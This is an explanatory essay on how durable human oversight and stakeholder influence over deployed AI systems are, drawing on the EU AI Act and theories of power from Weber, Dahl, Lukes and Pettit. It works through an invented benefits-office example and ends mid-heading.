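# How long human oversight and stakeholder influence over AI systems last after deployment

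## What oversight and influence mean once an AI system is in use

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch it operate and have the authority to step in, correct it or stop it, as a bank clerk does when he or she can reject a credit score. Stakeholder influence is broader and includes any effect that the people who use a system, work with it or live with its results have on decisions about it. For example, a residents' group that persuades a city not to buy face-recognition cameras has influence even though its members don't operate the software. The European Union's AI Act, the source of most of the examples below, requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, including many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing.

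People can lose oversight of an AI system, or influence over it, after it goes into use. The developer may find them costly, competitors may operate without them, or a government may change its policy. How much oversight and influence people keep under these pressures is a separate question from how much the rules gave them at the start.

### Deployment does not finish a system

An AI system is deployed once it is in real use, inside an organisation or by the public. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it. They may be the same organisation, but often a hospital or a bank uses a system made by a software company. The Act calls the developer a "provider". According to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider "places on the market" a system when it first makes it available in the EU, and "puts into service" a system when it supplies it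 for first use directly to a deployer or for its own use. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own staff therefore puts it into service, even if it never sells the system.

After launch, the system keeps changing, mostly because someone chooses to change it. The developer retrains the model or tightens a filter. A deployer that bought a tool to sort customers' letters starts using it to pick out suspected fraud. An assistant that could only answer questions gets access to a mailbox or a payment account, so its mistakes have new consequences. Eventually the developer retires the model, and everyone who built on it has to switch to another. Having a say over the launch does not automatically give a group a say over these later decisions. Even a group that the company consulted thoroughly may have no part in an update that changes what it was consulted about.

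The EU's AI Act covers some of this through the idea of a "substantial modification". This is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the initial check against the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A change that the provider foresaw and described in the assessment therefore falls outside the definition, however noticeable it is to users. The Act also expects the provider to run "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot the need for corrections. As a result, the party that built a system usually has the best view of how it is doing.

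### Who may have a say, and in what form

Besides the developer and the deployer, six kinds of people and bodies may have some say over a system in use:

- the human reviewer, whom the deployer assigns to check what the system produces;
- the user, who operates it or talks to it;
- the worker whose job it directs or changes;
- the affected person, such as a loan applicant, who may never see it;
- the regulator;
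- the court.

One person can have several of these roles at once. A nurse who uses a triage tool is a user and a worker, and may also be the reviewer.

It is easy to confuse an AI system's users with the people who oversee it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of an expert seminar held in summer 2025, describes a fleet of self-driving cars monitored by a remote operator. The operator can choose a different route or put a car into a safe state, while the passengers can only contact the operator. The report also treats patients who talk to a mental-health chatbot as users, not oversight personnel.

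What these parties can do ranges from hearing about a decision to reversing it.

| Instrument | What the holder can do | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn that a system is in use, or what part it played in a decision | Workers, affected people, regulators |
| Consultation | Give a view before someone else decides | Workers, users, communities |
| Appeal | Have a person or a court look at a decision again | Affected people |
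| Audit | Examine the system, its records or its results | Regulators, outside auditors, developers |
| Override | Set aside a particular output | Human reviewers |
| Suspension | Stop the system's use for a time | Deployers, developers, regulators, courts |
| Withdrawal | End its supply, or its use altogether | Developers, regulators |

The AI Act gives most of the weaker instruments to the people with the most at stake personally. The European Commission's *Article 26*, on the duties of deployers, requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It gives them no veto, though national labour law may add to it. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person facing a decision with legal or similarly significant effects ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right has exceptions,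 and an explanation does not change the decision. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act may also complain to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. The Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Obligations regarding other AI systems* that the authority takes such complaints into account in its work, which leaves the authority to decide whether to act.

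The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human reviewer can decline to use the system in a given case, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and notify the supplier and the regulator.

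Regulators are the next level of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 79* lets a national authority evaluate a system that it suspects of presenting a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawn system could therefore still be running in offices that had already bought it.

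The European Commission has enforcement power over the most advanced general-purpose models, which underlie many different products. According to its guidance on enforcement, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risk, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

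Under the Act, police who want to use a high-risk system to find a particular suspect in recorded footage generally need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

Several of these powers have not yet taken effect. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed obligations as those in the chapter containing Articles 14 and 26.

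People with no formal means of influence sometimes affect an AI system anyway. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University told the seminar how users investigate and document failures of the platforms they use, and find harms that expert audits often miss. She presented WeAudit, a website built with users and industry practitioners to support that work. A developer that receives such a finding may fix the problem, but this arrangement does not require it to.

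### Oversight, control and influence

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews the management and AI literature and proposes a distinction. Under this distinction, control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, engineers control a fuel-injection pump with limits set in advance because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise, while accident reports and appeals to a human are forms of oversight. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also depends on control, because someone who receives an alarm can prevent the accident only if they have a control they can use.

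Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight more broadly, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence what the system does or its effects. This includes stepping in while the system runs. A reviewer who blocks a wrong output before it reaches a customer is therefore exercising control by Manheim and Homewood's definition and oversight by Sterz and colleagues'. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary between control and oversight can shift. In their example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, the inspection is a form of control if the inspector is considered part of the line, and oversight if the two are considered separate. They add that this choice can affect how the company manages the line.

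The broader sense of oversight is closer to the AI Act, and it suits the question of what lasts because someone may later want to remove the authority to intervene. Oversight here means watching a system with the authority to act. Control means being able to determine what the system does, either by setting limits beforehand or by intervening as it runs. A reviewer whose stop button is not connected to anything has oversight without control. Influence requires neither. It can come from a complaint, a newspaper story or a lost contract, and it can last for years without being written into any rules.

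### Four conditions for effective oversight by a person

Sterz and colleagues argue that if the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, a person oversees a system effectively only if that person meets four conditions.

The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or if everyone in the workplace ignores the reviewer's decisions. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a reviewer using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

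Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a doctor with little experience of a disease may not notice that the system's diagnosis is wrong, and then the power to overrule it is of no use.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles can be so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts. The paper counts this as a loss of self-control, along with severe lack of sleep, but does not treat it as a moral failing.

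The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the person has to want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the override to mark down applicants of colour. The oversight would then make things worse even though every other condition held. A milder example is a personnel manager who is supposed to correct unfairness in a hiring tool but whose job is to invite only the candidates who look strongest.

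The paper takes the first three conditions together to be what moral responsibility requires, so an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. Langer and colleagues kept the same four conditions a year later, but some of the same people were involved, so the repetition is weak evidence of wider agreement. The definition also depends heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". The paper says that this vagueness is deliberate, since the conditions must be met to different degrees in a warehouse and an intensive-care ward, and that effectiveness comes in degrees. As a result, the definition does not settle how much is enough in a disputed case, which is where a deployer and a regulator are most likely to disagree.

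The conditions describe a reviewer at one moment, so they don't establish whether oversight will last. A reviewer can later lose any of them while keeping the same formal authority. For example, Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report every time they override the system may stop overriding it if they expect trouble explaining themselves. The evidence on how well reviewers perform in practice is mixed.

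### Hosted and released models

Who can change or stop a system also depends on where the model runs. A model consists of weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer of a released model may give the weights to a single customer or publish them for anyone to download. People often call a model with published weights "open-weight" or, more loosely, "open-source".

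A developer that hosts a model can alter it for every customer at once, close an account, or switch the model off. Manheim and Homewood point out that a customer who reaches a model through a programming interface may still get round its safeguards by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further), but the developer can notice and respond. Once other people hold copies of the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but has no technical means of making them install it.

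EU legislators took account of this in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate sexual imagery of people without their consent. The recitals (the explanatory opening) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a platform or a web interface, could track and report misuse. If people get round the safeguards, the corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

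Hosting a model and distributing its weights give regulators and deployers different amounts of influence. When one company hosts the model, a regulator can deal with that company alone, and an order the company obeys takes effect everywhere. But deployers then depend on the host. A hospital's reviewers can spend a year learning where a hosted model goes wrong, then find that an update has changed the errors it makes, and the hospital may have no way to keep the old version. A hospital with its own copy of the weights can stay on the version it knows, but the regulator then has to find the hospital and everyone else with a copy.

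### Durability

Durability is the degree to which the holder of a right could still use it later to prevail against opposition. Opposition is the most important part of this definition, and it comes from the idea in political theory that power is the ability to prevail against opposition.

A right that has been used only when nobody objected is untested, however often it has been used. Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office rejects thirty of the system's recommendations in a month, and the office accepts all thirty rejections. The reviewer's decision may stand whatever the manager thinks of it. Or the manager may have happened to agree every time, and would have overruled or reassigned the reviewer at the first rejection that cost real money. The monthly figures would be the same in either case. One rejection that the manager tried and failed to overturn would be stronger evidence of the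 reviewer's power than the thirty that nobody opposed.

An untested right can still be strong. Some rights work because the other side expects to lose and gives way early. The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. If a provider agrees in those talks to strengthen a safeguard, it may have been persuaded, or it may want to avoid a fine of 3% of turnover. An outsider usually cannot tell which, and would learn more from a case where the provider refused.

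A right to oversee or influence an AI system may pass a test once and fail it later, because circumstances can change while the wording of the right stays the same. Experienced reviewers may leave and the deployer may not replace them. An office may close its backup paper process, so that stopping the system now means stopping the service. A developer may publish the weights of a model it used to host, so that an order to withdraw the model no longer removes the copies already on other people's machines.

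## Power as the ability to prevail against opposition

About a century ago, the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on, in the English wording quoted in *Power and Integrated Health Care*. A reviewer has power in this sense if their decision stands although the manager tried to reverse it. *Basics of Studying Power*, by the sociologist William Domhoff, uses another translation, in which people realise their will "even against the resistance of others". The word "even" makes clear that people can have power when no one is opposing them, as long as they could still get their way if someone did.

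Weber defines power as a probability, so it is a matter of degree. His definition also allows power to come from any source. A residents' group that the mayor fears because journalists listen to it may have more power over a city's cameras than an official panel with a right to give advice. But the definition includes no method for estimating the probability, so it is hard to compare the group's power with the panel's.

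### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed identifying power by comparing what people do with what they would otherwise have done. In his example, a man on a street corner silently commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who orders drivers to turn off a road does have power over them if they turn when they would otherwise have gone straight.

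Dahl describes a power relation by its base, means, scope and amount. The base is the resources an actor can draw on, and the means are what the actor does with them. The scope is the responses the actor can get from the other side. For example, a US president's power over the Senate may have patronage as its base, the promise of a judgeship as its means, and votes on a presidential veto as its scope. If a regulator oversees an AI system, the base might be the legal power to fine the provider, the means might be a letter threatening a fine, and the scope might be the withdrawal of a model.

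The amount of power, which Dahl calls M, is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability of the outcome if the actor acts, and p2 is its probability if the actor does not. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. Dahl's power over Jones's reading therefore depends on the means he uses. M reaches its maximum of 1 when the actor always gets a response that would never have happened otherwise. It can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

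Dahl adds that there must be some connection between the two sides and that the actor must act before the other side responds. In his example, a company president announces policies that the top officials always carry out, but an investigation finds that the head of sales suggested every one of them beforehand. Someone who looked only at the announcements would wrongly credit the president.

M does not put all actors on one scale. Dahl can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can keep about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks no one can say who has more power without first deciding that the two kinds of response are comparable. The same problem arises in comparing a panel that can get one city's software suspended with a regulator that can fine a company. M is more useful for comparing the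 same actor under different conditions or at different times.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a city uses a scoring system to choose which benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. When a panel of residents sees signs of errors in a district, it may ask the benefits office to suspend the system there, and the office decides. The panel makes 30 requests over several years. The office has no objection to 20 and opposes the other 10 because a suspension would be expensive. To estimate p2, a researcher finds 30 matched cases with similar errors in which the panel made no request. The office would not have objected to a suspension in 20 of these cases and would have opposed it in the other 10.

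| Position of the office | Suspended after a request | Suspended without a request | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | 18 of 20 (0.9) | 12 of 20 (0.6) | 0.3 |
| Opposed | 1 of 10 (0.1) | 0 of 10 (0) | 0.1 |
| All cases together | 19 of 30 (0.63) | 12 of 30 (0.4) | 0.23 |

The city grants nearly two-thirds of the panel's requests, but most of those suspensions would probably have happened anyway, and only one went against the office's wishes. The relevant figure for Weber's definition is 0.1, and it rests on that single suspension. If requests made no difference, that suspension would have been just as likely to appear among the matched cases.

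Separating opposed from unopposed cases also matters for judging change over time. Suppose the city starts to rely on the system for savings, so the office now opposes 25 of every 30 requests. If the panel's success rates on opposed and unopposed requests stayed the same, it would win about 7 of the 30, and its overall success rate would drop from 63% to 23%. The panel would be as able to overcome opposition as before but would meet it more often, so an observer who looked only at the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the panel's power had eroded.

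Real figures of this kind would be hard to collect, because the researcher has to establish the office's position before the decision, for instance from an internal memo or a cost estimate. If the researcher counts a case as opposed only when the office refuses the request, every case in which the panel overcame resistance will count as unopposed, and M under opposition will always be zero.

The panel might also look influential because it is good at guessing what will be decided. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator who always guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would therefore top the ranking, even though he influenced nobody. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. A residents' panel would be a chameleon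 if its members asked for a suspension only after a friendly official told them that one was coming. Matching the cases by their errors would not reveal this, but dated emails might.

Dahl accepted that the data his definition requires may be rare. He defended it as a standard for judging cruder measures, so that researchers at least know how their figures are defective. The percentage of requests that a deployer grants is one such measure. It leaves out p2, the probability that the deployer would have done the same thing without the request, and any opposition to the request.

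### Luck and formal authority

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports that the political theorist Brian Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you try "decisiveness". In the table, luck corresponds to Dahl's p2 and decisiveness to M. According to Barry, the more opposition an actor can overcome while remaining decisive, the more power it has. For example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

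In these terms, the invented panel is lucky in 12 of 20 cases when the office does not object. It is decisive in some of the others, and it has very little power. Barry's version also shows that two rows are not enough, because an office that merely finds a suspension inconvenient is a weaker opponent than one that would lose half its budget. A full description would give M for each level of opposition, and M would probably fall to zero at some level.

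Nothing in the table depends on what the panel's rules say. Formal power is what the rules grant, and effective power is what the holder could achieve if opposed. In Dahl's terms, a formal right is one possible base of power, and M under opposition measures what the holder can do with it. This panel has a formal right only to ask, and it scores 0.1. Another panel might have a formal right to order a suspension and also score 0.1 if the office called each new run of the software a "pilot" exempt from the order.

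Domhoff lists four signs that researchers use to infer who has power: who benefits, who holds the important positions, who wins disputes, and who has a reputation for power. He warns that people in important positions may have only formal authority. He considers winning disputes closest to the definition of power, but also the hardest sign to use accurately, because parts of a decision may stay hidden and participants exaggerate or forget their roles. He therefore recommends using several signs with different faults. To study oversight of an AI system, a researcher would need a record of disputes and their outcomes as well as a list of committee members, which shows who holds the positions.

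### Does power need resistance at all?

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023) argues that Weber's followers have overemphasized resistance. He distinguishes four concepts, starting with power-to, the capacity to bring about an outcome. Power-with is the capacity to do so with other people's assistance, and power-despite is the capacity to do so although others resist. Power-over is a relation in which the holder can get other agents to act in certain ways.

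In his view, theorists from Weber onwards have confused power-over with power-despite, and so think that all social power is power over others. Either kind can exist without the other. A hospital's safety committee has power over nurses who gladly follow its instructions, even if none of them has ever resisted. A hospital that lets its contract for a diagnostic system expire over the developer's protests gets its way despite resistance, but it doesn't make the developer do anything.

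Abizadeh's own definition of an agent's social power is the capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes O with the assistance of agents X and despite the resistance of agents Y. Either group may be empty. The idea of assistance comes from Hannah Arendt, who thought of power as people's ability to act together. Assistance can be deliberate joint action, or coordination that may or may not be strategic. So a group whose members all cooperate has social power even if it could not overcome a single opponent.

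Some theorists still defend a closer link between power-to and power over others. *Beyond the Prepositions* (Gaventa, 2020) reports Pansardi's view that the social relations on which power-to depends are themselves relations of power-over.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects instead that Abizadeh's definition is too broad because it makes all power of agents social. Presumably, this is because the sets of assisting agents (X) and resisting agents (Y) may both be empty, so a person who moves a stone on a deserted beach would have social power. Kolodny replaces the resisting agents with "patients", meaning the people affected. He defines social power as the capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of X, thereby affecting Y, without reference to resistance.

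Abizadeh and Kolodny agree that people can have power without being able to overcome resistance, and their examples of cooperation make this hard to deny. Power despite resistance is therefore only one part of power, but it is the part that matters for how long oversight lasts, because someone who wants to get rid of oversight is by definition resisting it.

Both definitions also draw attention to people who are not prominent in Dahl's formula. The panel's one success against opposition may have depended on a councillor who asked questions, a journalist who printed the answers and a technician who switched the system off. If the councillor retires and the journalist changes jobs, p1 falls even though the panel has the same rights and the office resists no harder. Kolodny's patients include the district's benefit claimants, who may gain or lose from a suspension they did not ask for, so a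 panel with power over an AI system also has some power over them.

### Issues that never reach a decision

In the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to approaches like Dahl's because they start from decisions people actually make. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also have power if they can keep a troublesome issue from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes later made this the second of three dimensions of power. The first is winning open decisions, and the third is shaping what people want or will accept.

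Agenda control can distort the measure M by keeping some cases out of the count. In the invented example, suppose the panel's terms of reference exclude "technical matters", and the panel's secretary, a city employee, used this rule to return 20 further requests unanswered. Suppose also that the office opposed all 20 and that similar cases without a request never ended in suspension. The panel then succeeded in 1 of 30 opposed cases instead of 1 of 10, so M falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. The original figure was correct for the requests that the office considered, but it overstated what the panel could do.

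Researchers can observe this kind of agenda control if they have the right documents. They could compare the issues members tried to raise with the ones that appeared on the agenda, and note who removed the rest. They could also list all important changes to the system, such as a new data source or a lower threshold for flagging a claim, and check how many went to the panel before they took effect. If the panel discusses the wording of letters to claimants while the office changes the threshold without consulting it, the panel influences only a minor part of the system.

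Gaventa, who studied under Lukes, distinguishes closed, invited and claimed spaces for political action. A panel set up by a city is an invited space, and whoever issues the invitation often writes the agenda. But people can raise an excluded issue elsewhere, for instance at a demonstration or in court. The panel is therefore weak on issues left off its agenda, but residents may still have power over them.

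### Wants that other people have shaped

Power is much harder to detect when it shapes what people want. In his early research on a poor mining valley in Appalachia, Gaventa expected inequality to cause rebellion but mostly found acceptance. He argued that local elites had won the open decisions and gradually kept important issues off the agenda, and that over time people had come to feel powerless and accept their situation. In a more recent American example from Lukes and Haglund, supporters of estate tax repeal presented it as help for small farmers, although the very rich benefited by far the most.

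If this happens to the people who oversee an AI system, they make fewer requests, and the cases where they would have met opposition never arise. For example, if residents believe that every fraud system wrongly flags one claimant in five and that nothing can be done, they won't ask for a suspension. No statistic based on their requests will include the suspension they would have wanted had they known better. M can only be applied to an actor with a settled aim, whereas Lukes's third dimension concerns how the actor came to have that aim.

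The danger is that a researcher can explain away any satisfied person as someone whose wants have been manipulated. Residents might know all the facts and still prefer the scoring system to the slow manual checks it replaced. A researcher can also overlook resistance. When Gaventa returned to the valley in later work, he found dozens of examples of organising and resistance that he had missed earlier or that had begun since. The anthropologist James Scott had already criticised his first book for underplaying resistance. Some of the acceptance Gaventa set out to explain may have been a visitor's misreading.

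A fairer test is to change what people know and see whether their wishes change. A city could give half of a panel's members the office's briefing on the scoring system and the other half a briefing from an independent auditor. If many more in the second group wanted to suspend the system, that would be evidence that the office's briefing had been holding demand down, though not proof that the office intended this. Where an experiment isn't possible, researchers can compare places, as Lukes and Haglund do when they argue that a comparison with British coverage reveals the influence of corporate owners on American news.

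AI systems complicate this dimension because they can be a source of people's beliefs. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes three ways people use AI to exercise power over others: by affecting their interests, changing their options, and shaping their beliefs and desires. One of his examples is Google's search algorithm, which many people depend on to find out how to vote or where to get vaccinated. A claimant who wants to know whether a scoring system is fair might ask the city's chatbot, but the city chose that chatbot and wrote its instructions. A study of the panel's power should then include an audit of the chatbot's answers.

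### A veto that nobody has to use

Suppose a city council can veto any new use of the scoring system but has not done so in five years. One explanation is that the benefits office drops any plan it expects the council to reject. Dahl's measure has trouble with this case because there are no vetoes from which to estimate p1, and because the office responds before the council acts, which violates Dahl's condition about timing.

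Barry and the political scientist Keith Dowding are reluctant to call such benefits power when the beneficiary does nothing to get them. Dowding calls people "systematically lucky" if their position in society brings them what they want without any action by them. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues against both. He describes a mafia godfather whose men guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. Lesser bosses, who have to plead and bribe, envy his power. Abizadeh calls this kind of power "elicitory", because the holder obtains an outcome without any intentional action.

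The godfather is a convincing example, but it doesn't show that everyone who gets what they want has power. Dowding usefully distinguishes powerful people, who can respond when someone challenges their interests, from merely lucky people, who cannot. The council has power over new uses if the office wants to go ahead with some of them but holds back because a veto would stop them. If the office holds back only because it shares the council's views, the council is merely lucky, and may discover this when a new head of the office disagrees.

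Lukes and Haglund challenge Dowding's test. They argue that capitalists can constrain a government without responding to anything, because elections depend on the economy, which depends on what capitalists do in the normal course of business. So the ability to respond is good evidence of power, but a group may be powerful without deliberately responding.

M can still be useful if the researcher compares places with and without the right to veto, rather than cases with and without a veto. To use invented figures again, if offices abandon 60% of their most intrusive plans in cities where a council can veto them, and 20% in similar cities where it cannot, having the right makes a difference of 0.4. This comparison measures the effect of holding the right even if nobody ever exercises it.

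### A veto that would fail

The same five years without a veto could have the opposite explanation. The council may dislike several new uses but expect the office to relabel them as routine updates and go ahead anyway. Or its members may fear that the mayor will cut the budget for their own projects. Lukes and Haglund describe something similar in American workplaces, where companies face mild penalties for breaking labour law and can prolong a conflict until workers run out of resources. Workers who foresee this may never try to form a union.

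The strong veto and the hopeless one have the same public record, with no vetoes and no defeats. The office's files would help to tell them apart. They should contain plans that staff dropped or rewrote with the council in mind if the veto is strong, and plans that went ahead unchanged despite council members' private objections if it is hopeless. Interviews with council members could also show whether they considered a veto and why they decided against it.

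An attempted veto would be better evidence than any of this, but the council may have good reason to avoid one. If it suspects that its veto is weak, a failed attempt would confirm that to the office. Clear tests of such rights are probably rare, because holders of weak rights have an incentive not to test them and holders of strong rights seldom need to.

### Influence by persuasion

Now suppose the panel shows the benefits office that the scoring system wrongly flags people who have recently moved house. The office had opposed suspending the system, but the evidence persuades it to do so. The panel made a difference, so M is positive. Lazar would also count this as an exercise of power, since his examples of power include giving someone evidence that changes their beliefs and desires. Weber's wording also allows this, because he does not restrict what the probability of success rests on.

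It is less clear whether the panel prevailed against opposition. The office opposed the suspension at first but supported it by the end of the discussion, so nobody had to act against their own judgement. If the panel can regularly persuade offices that begin by disagreeing, this is a real ability and may last for years. But it works only on an office that is willing to be persuaded by evidence. A new director who cares mostly about savings could accept every fact about people who have moved house and still refuse a suspension, and the panel would then need some means of influence other than evidence.

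It is therefore better to count persuasion as influence, and to count it as power despite resistance only if the panel could have won even if the office had remained unconvinced. Persuasion can still lead to such power. While the director agrees, the panel might get the city to write a suspension rule into the supplier's contract or a local law. The rule may then bind a later director who disagrees.

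### From power to durability

Weber's idea is useful for studying durability because it directs attention to cases where there was opposition. These cases are a better guide to whether oversight or influence will last than the overall record is, although there may be few of them. A researcher also has to say how strong the opposition was, because a panel that has prevailed over an irritated manager might still lose to a city that needs the system to balance its budget.

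However, M measures power under the conditions in which the cases occurred. Whether that power will last depends on its base and on who could take it away. Two panels may both have an M of 0.5 against opposition, one because a statute supports it and the other because the head of the benefits office has promised to honour its requests. They have equal power today, but the second panel could lose its power within hours if the head breaks that promise.

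Measuring each holder of power separately can also make oversight look weaker than it is. Suppose a regulator and a court would both stop a harmful system, and either could do it alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an M of zero as long as the other acts. Abizadeh (2025) argues that an agent can exercise power effectively even when the outcome would have happened without the agent's action, and this seems right here. The overlap makes oversight more durable, because a developer who wanted to keep the system running would have to defeat both.

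M also leaves out the resources it takes to win. Lukes and Haglund point out that the losing side may use its power to make the winner spend a lot of them. A panel that needs two years and most of its volunteers to obtain one suspension has prevailed, but it may be unable to do so again.

Finally, a definition centred on resistance barely covers the many occasions when nobody resists. In the invented example, an M of 0.3 over 20 unopposed requests amounts to about six suspensions that would not otherwise have happened, compared with one for the ten opposed requests. Most of the panel's benefit to claimants therefore came from influence the office was content to allow, and the panel has no means of keeping that influence if the office changes its mind.

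## Influence that depends on the developer's goodwill

Developers and deployers of AI systems often give the public a say that lasts only as long as they choose to honour it. They set up a consultation, choose whom to invite and decide afterwards what to do with the results. Participants may change the system a great deal, but the organiser decides whether they are consulted again.

### Revocable and entrenched rights

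In the 1910s the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations. If a contract obliges a company to consult a panel before each update, the panel has a claim and the company has a matching duty. A power, in Hohfeld's sense, is the ability to change someone's legal position. A panel has a power if its vote makes it unlawful for the company to keep using a system. A party has an immunity if another party has no power to change its legal position.

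If the contract lets the company amend its terms at a month's notice, the panel still has a claim to consultation, but the claim is revocable because the company has the power to abolish it. The claim would be entrenched if the company needed the consent of the panel, a court or a legislature to remove it. Entrenchment gives the panel an immunity, but only against particular parties. A statute, for example, can protect the panel from the company but not from the parliament that passed it.

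How much a right allows is separate from how hard it is to remove. A company could let a panel stop any product and still be free to dissolve the panel the next week. A law could entitle workers to just one letter a year about the software that schedules their shifts, and no employer could cancel that entitlement. An employer might still ignore the law and never send the letter, and the workers would then need a court or regulator willing to act.

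The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination helps explain what is wrong with influence that a developer can revoke, even if it never does. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another by holding arbitrary power over them, which it can use as it pleases. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) uses the example of a benevolent dictator. The subjects may live well for decades, but they have no guarantee that this will continue. They also have a reason to keep the dictator happy, and a panel that a company can dissolve may hold back its harshest criticism for the same reason.

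In Pettit's theory, people are dominated when they are exposed to another's will, even if the other party is unlikely to harm them. A decent company could honour an informal promise for longer than a parliament keeps a statute in force. The theory therefore can't predict how long a group's influence will last, but it can identify whose change of mind could end it.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation comes from Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about urban planning in American cities in 1969. Her "ladder" has eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to win people's support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein called the middle three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because people may hear and be heard, but officials still make the decision. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens share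 decisions or make them.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies Arnstein's analysis to AI companies. The companies choose the questions for public input and keep what she called the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of the answers. This puts most of their consultations in the middle of her ladder.

A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't always better. The International Association for Public Participation publishes a similar scale, from "inform" to "empower", on which the appropriate level depends on the purpose, the time and the money available. Arnstein's ladder measures how much say people have at one moment, not how long they will keep it. A company could use an internal memo to put residents on the top rung, then remove them the same way.

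### The argument that participation lacks teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés use Pettit's idea to criticise participatory AI, the practice of involving affected people in the design of AI systems. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An AI system that helps decide who receives benefits, or what people see online, exercises power over them. Its developers and deployers share in that power because they chose the design.
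2. This power is arbitrary if the people subject to it have no guarantee of how the developers will use it, even if they use it well.
3. Participation provides a guarantee only if developers cannot exclude participants or disregard their views at will.
4. In current participatory design, developers decide whom to invite, how to use what people contribute and whether they have given it enough weight.
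5. Participation of this kind therefore leaves the developers' power arbitrary. It lacks "teeth".

Influence that depends on the developer's goodwill has been compared to voluntary ethics guidelines, which have a poor record. Each company does best by ignoring the guidelines while others follow them, although all would be better off if everyone complied than if none did. Similarly, a developer that consults stakeholders thoroughly may lose months to a competitor that doesn't. A legal duty on both would remove that disadvantage, so even a well-meaning developer might prefer one.

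The conclusion follows from the premises, but Maas and Moreno Inglés go too far when they also claim that toothless participation leaves the distribution of power as it would have been without any participation. Participants may learn how the system works, meet allies and obtain a public promise that a journalist can later cite against the company. In Dahl's terms, they may raise the probability of the outcome they want, though they can't count on keeping that gain.

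### Himmelreich's objection

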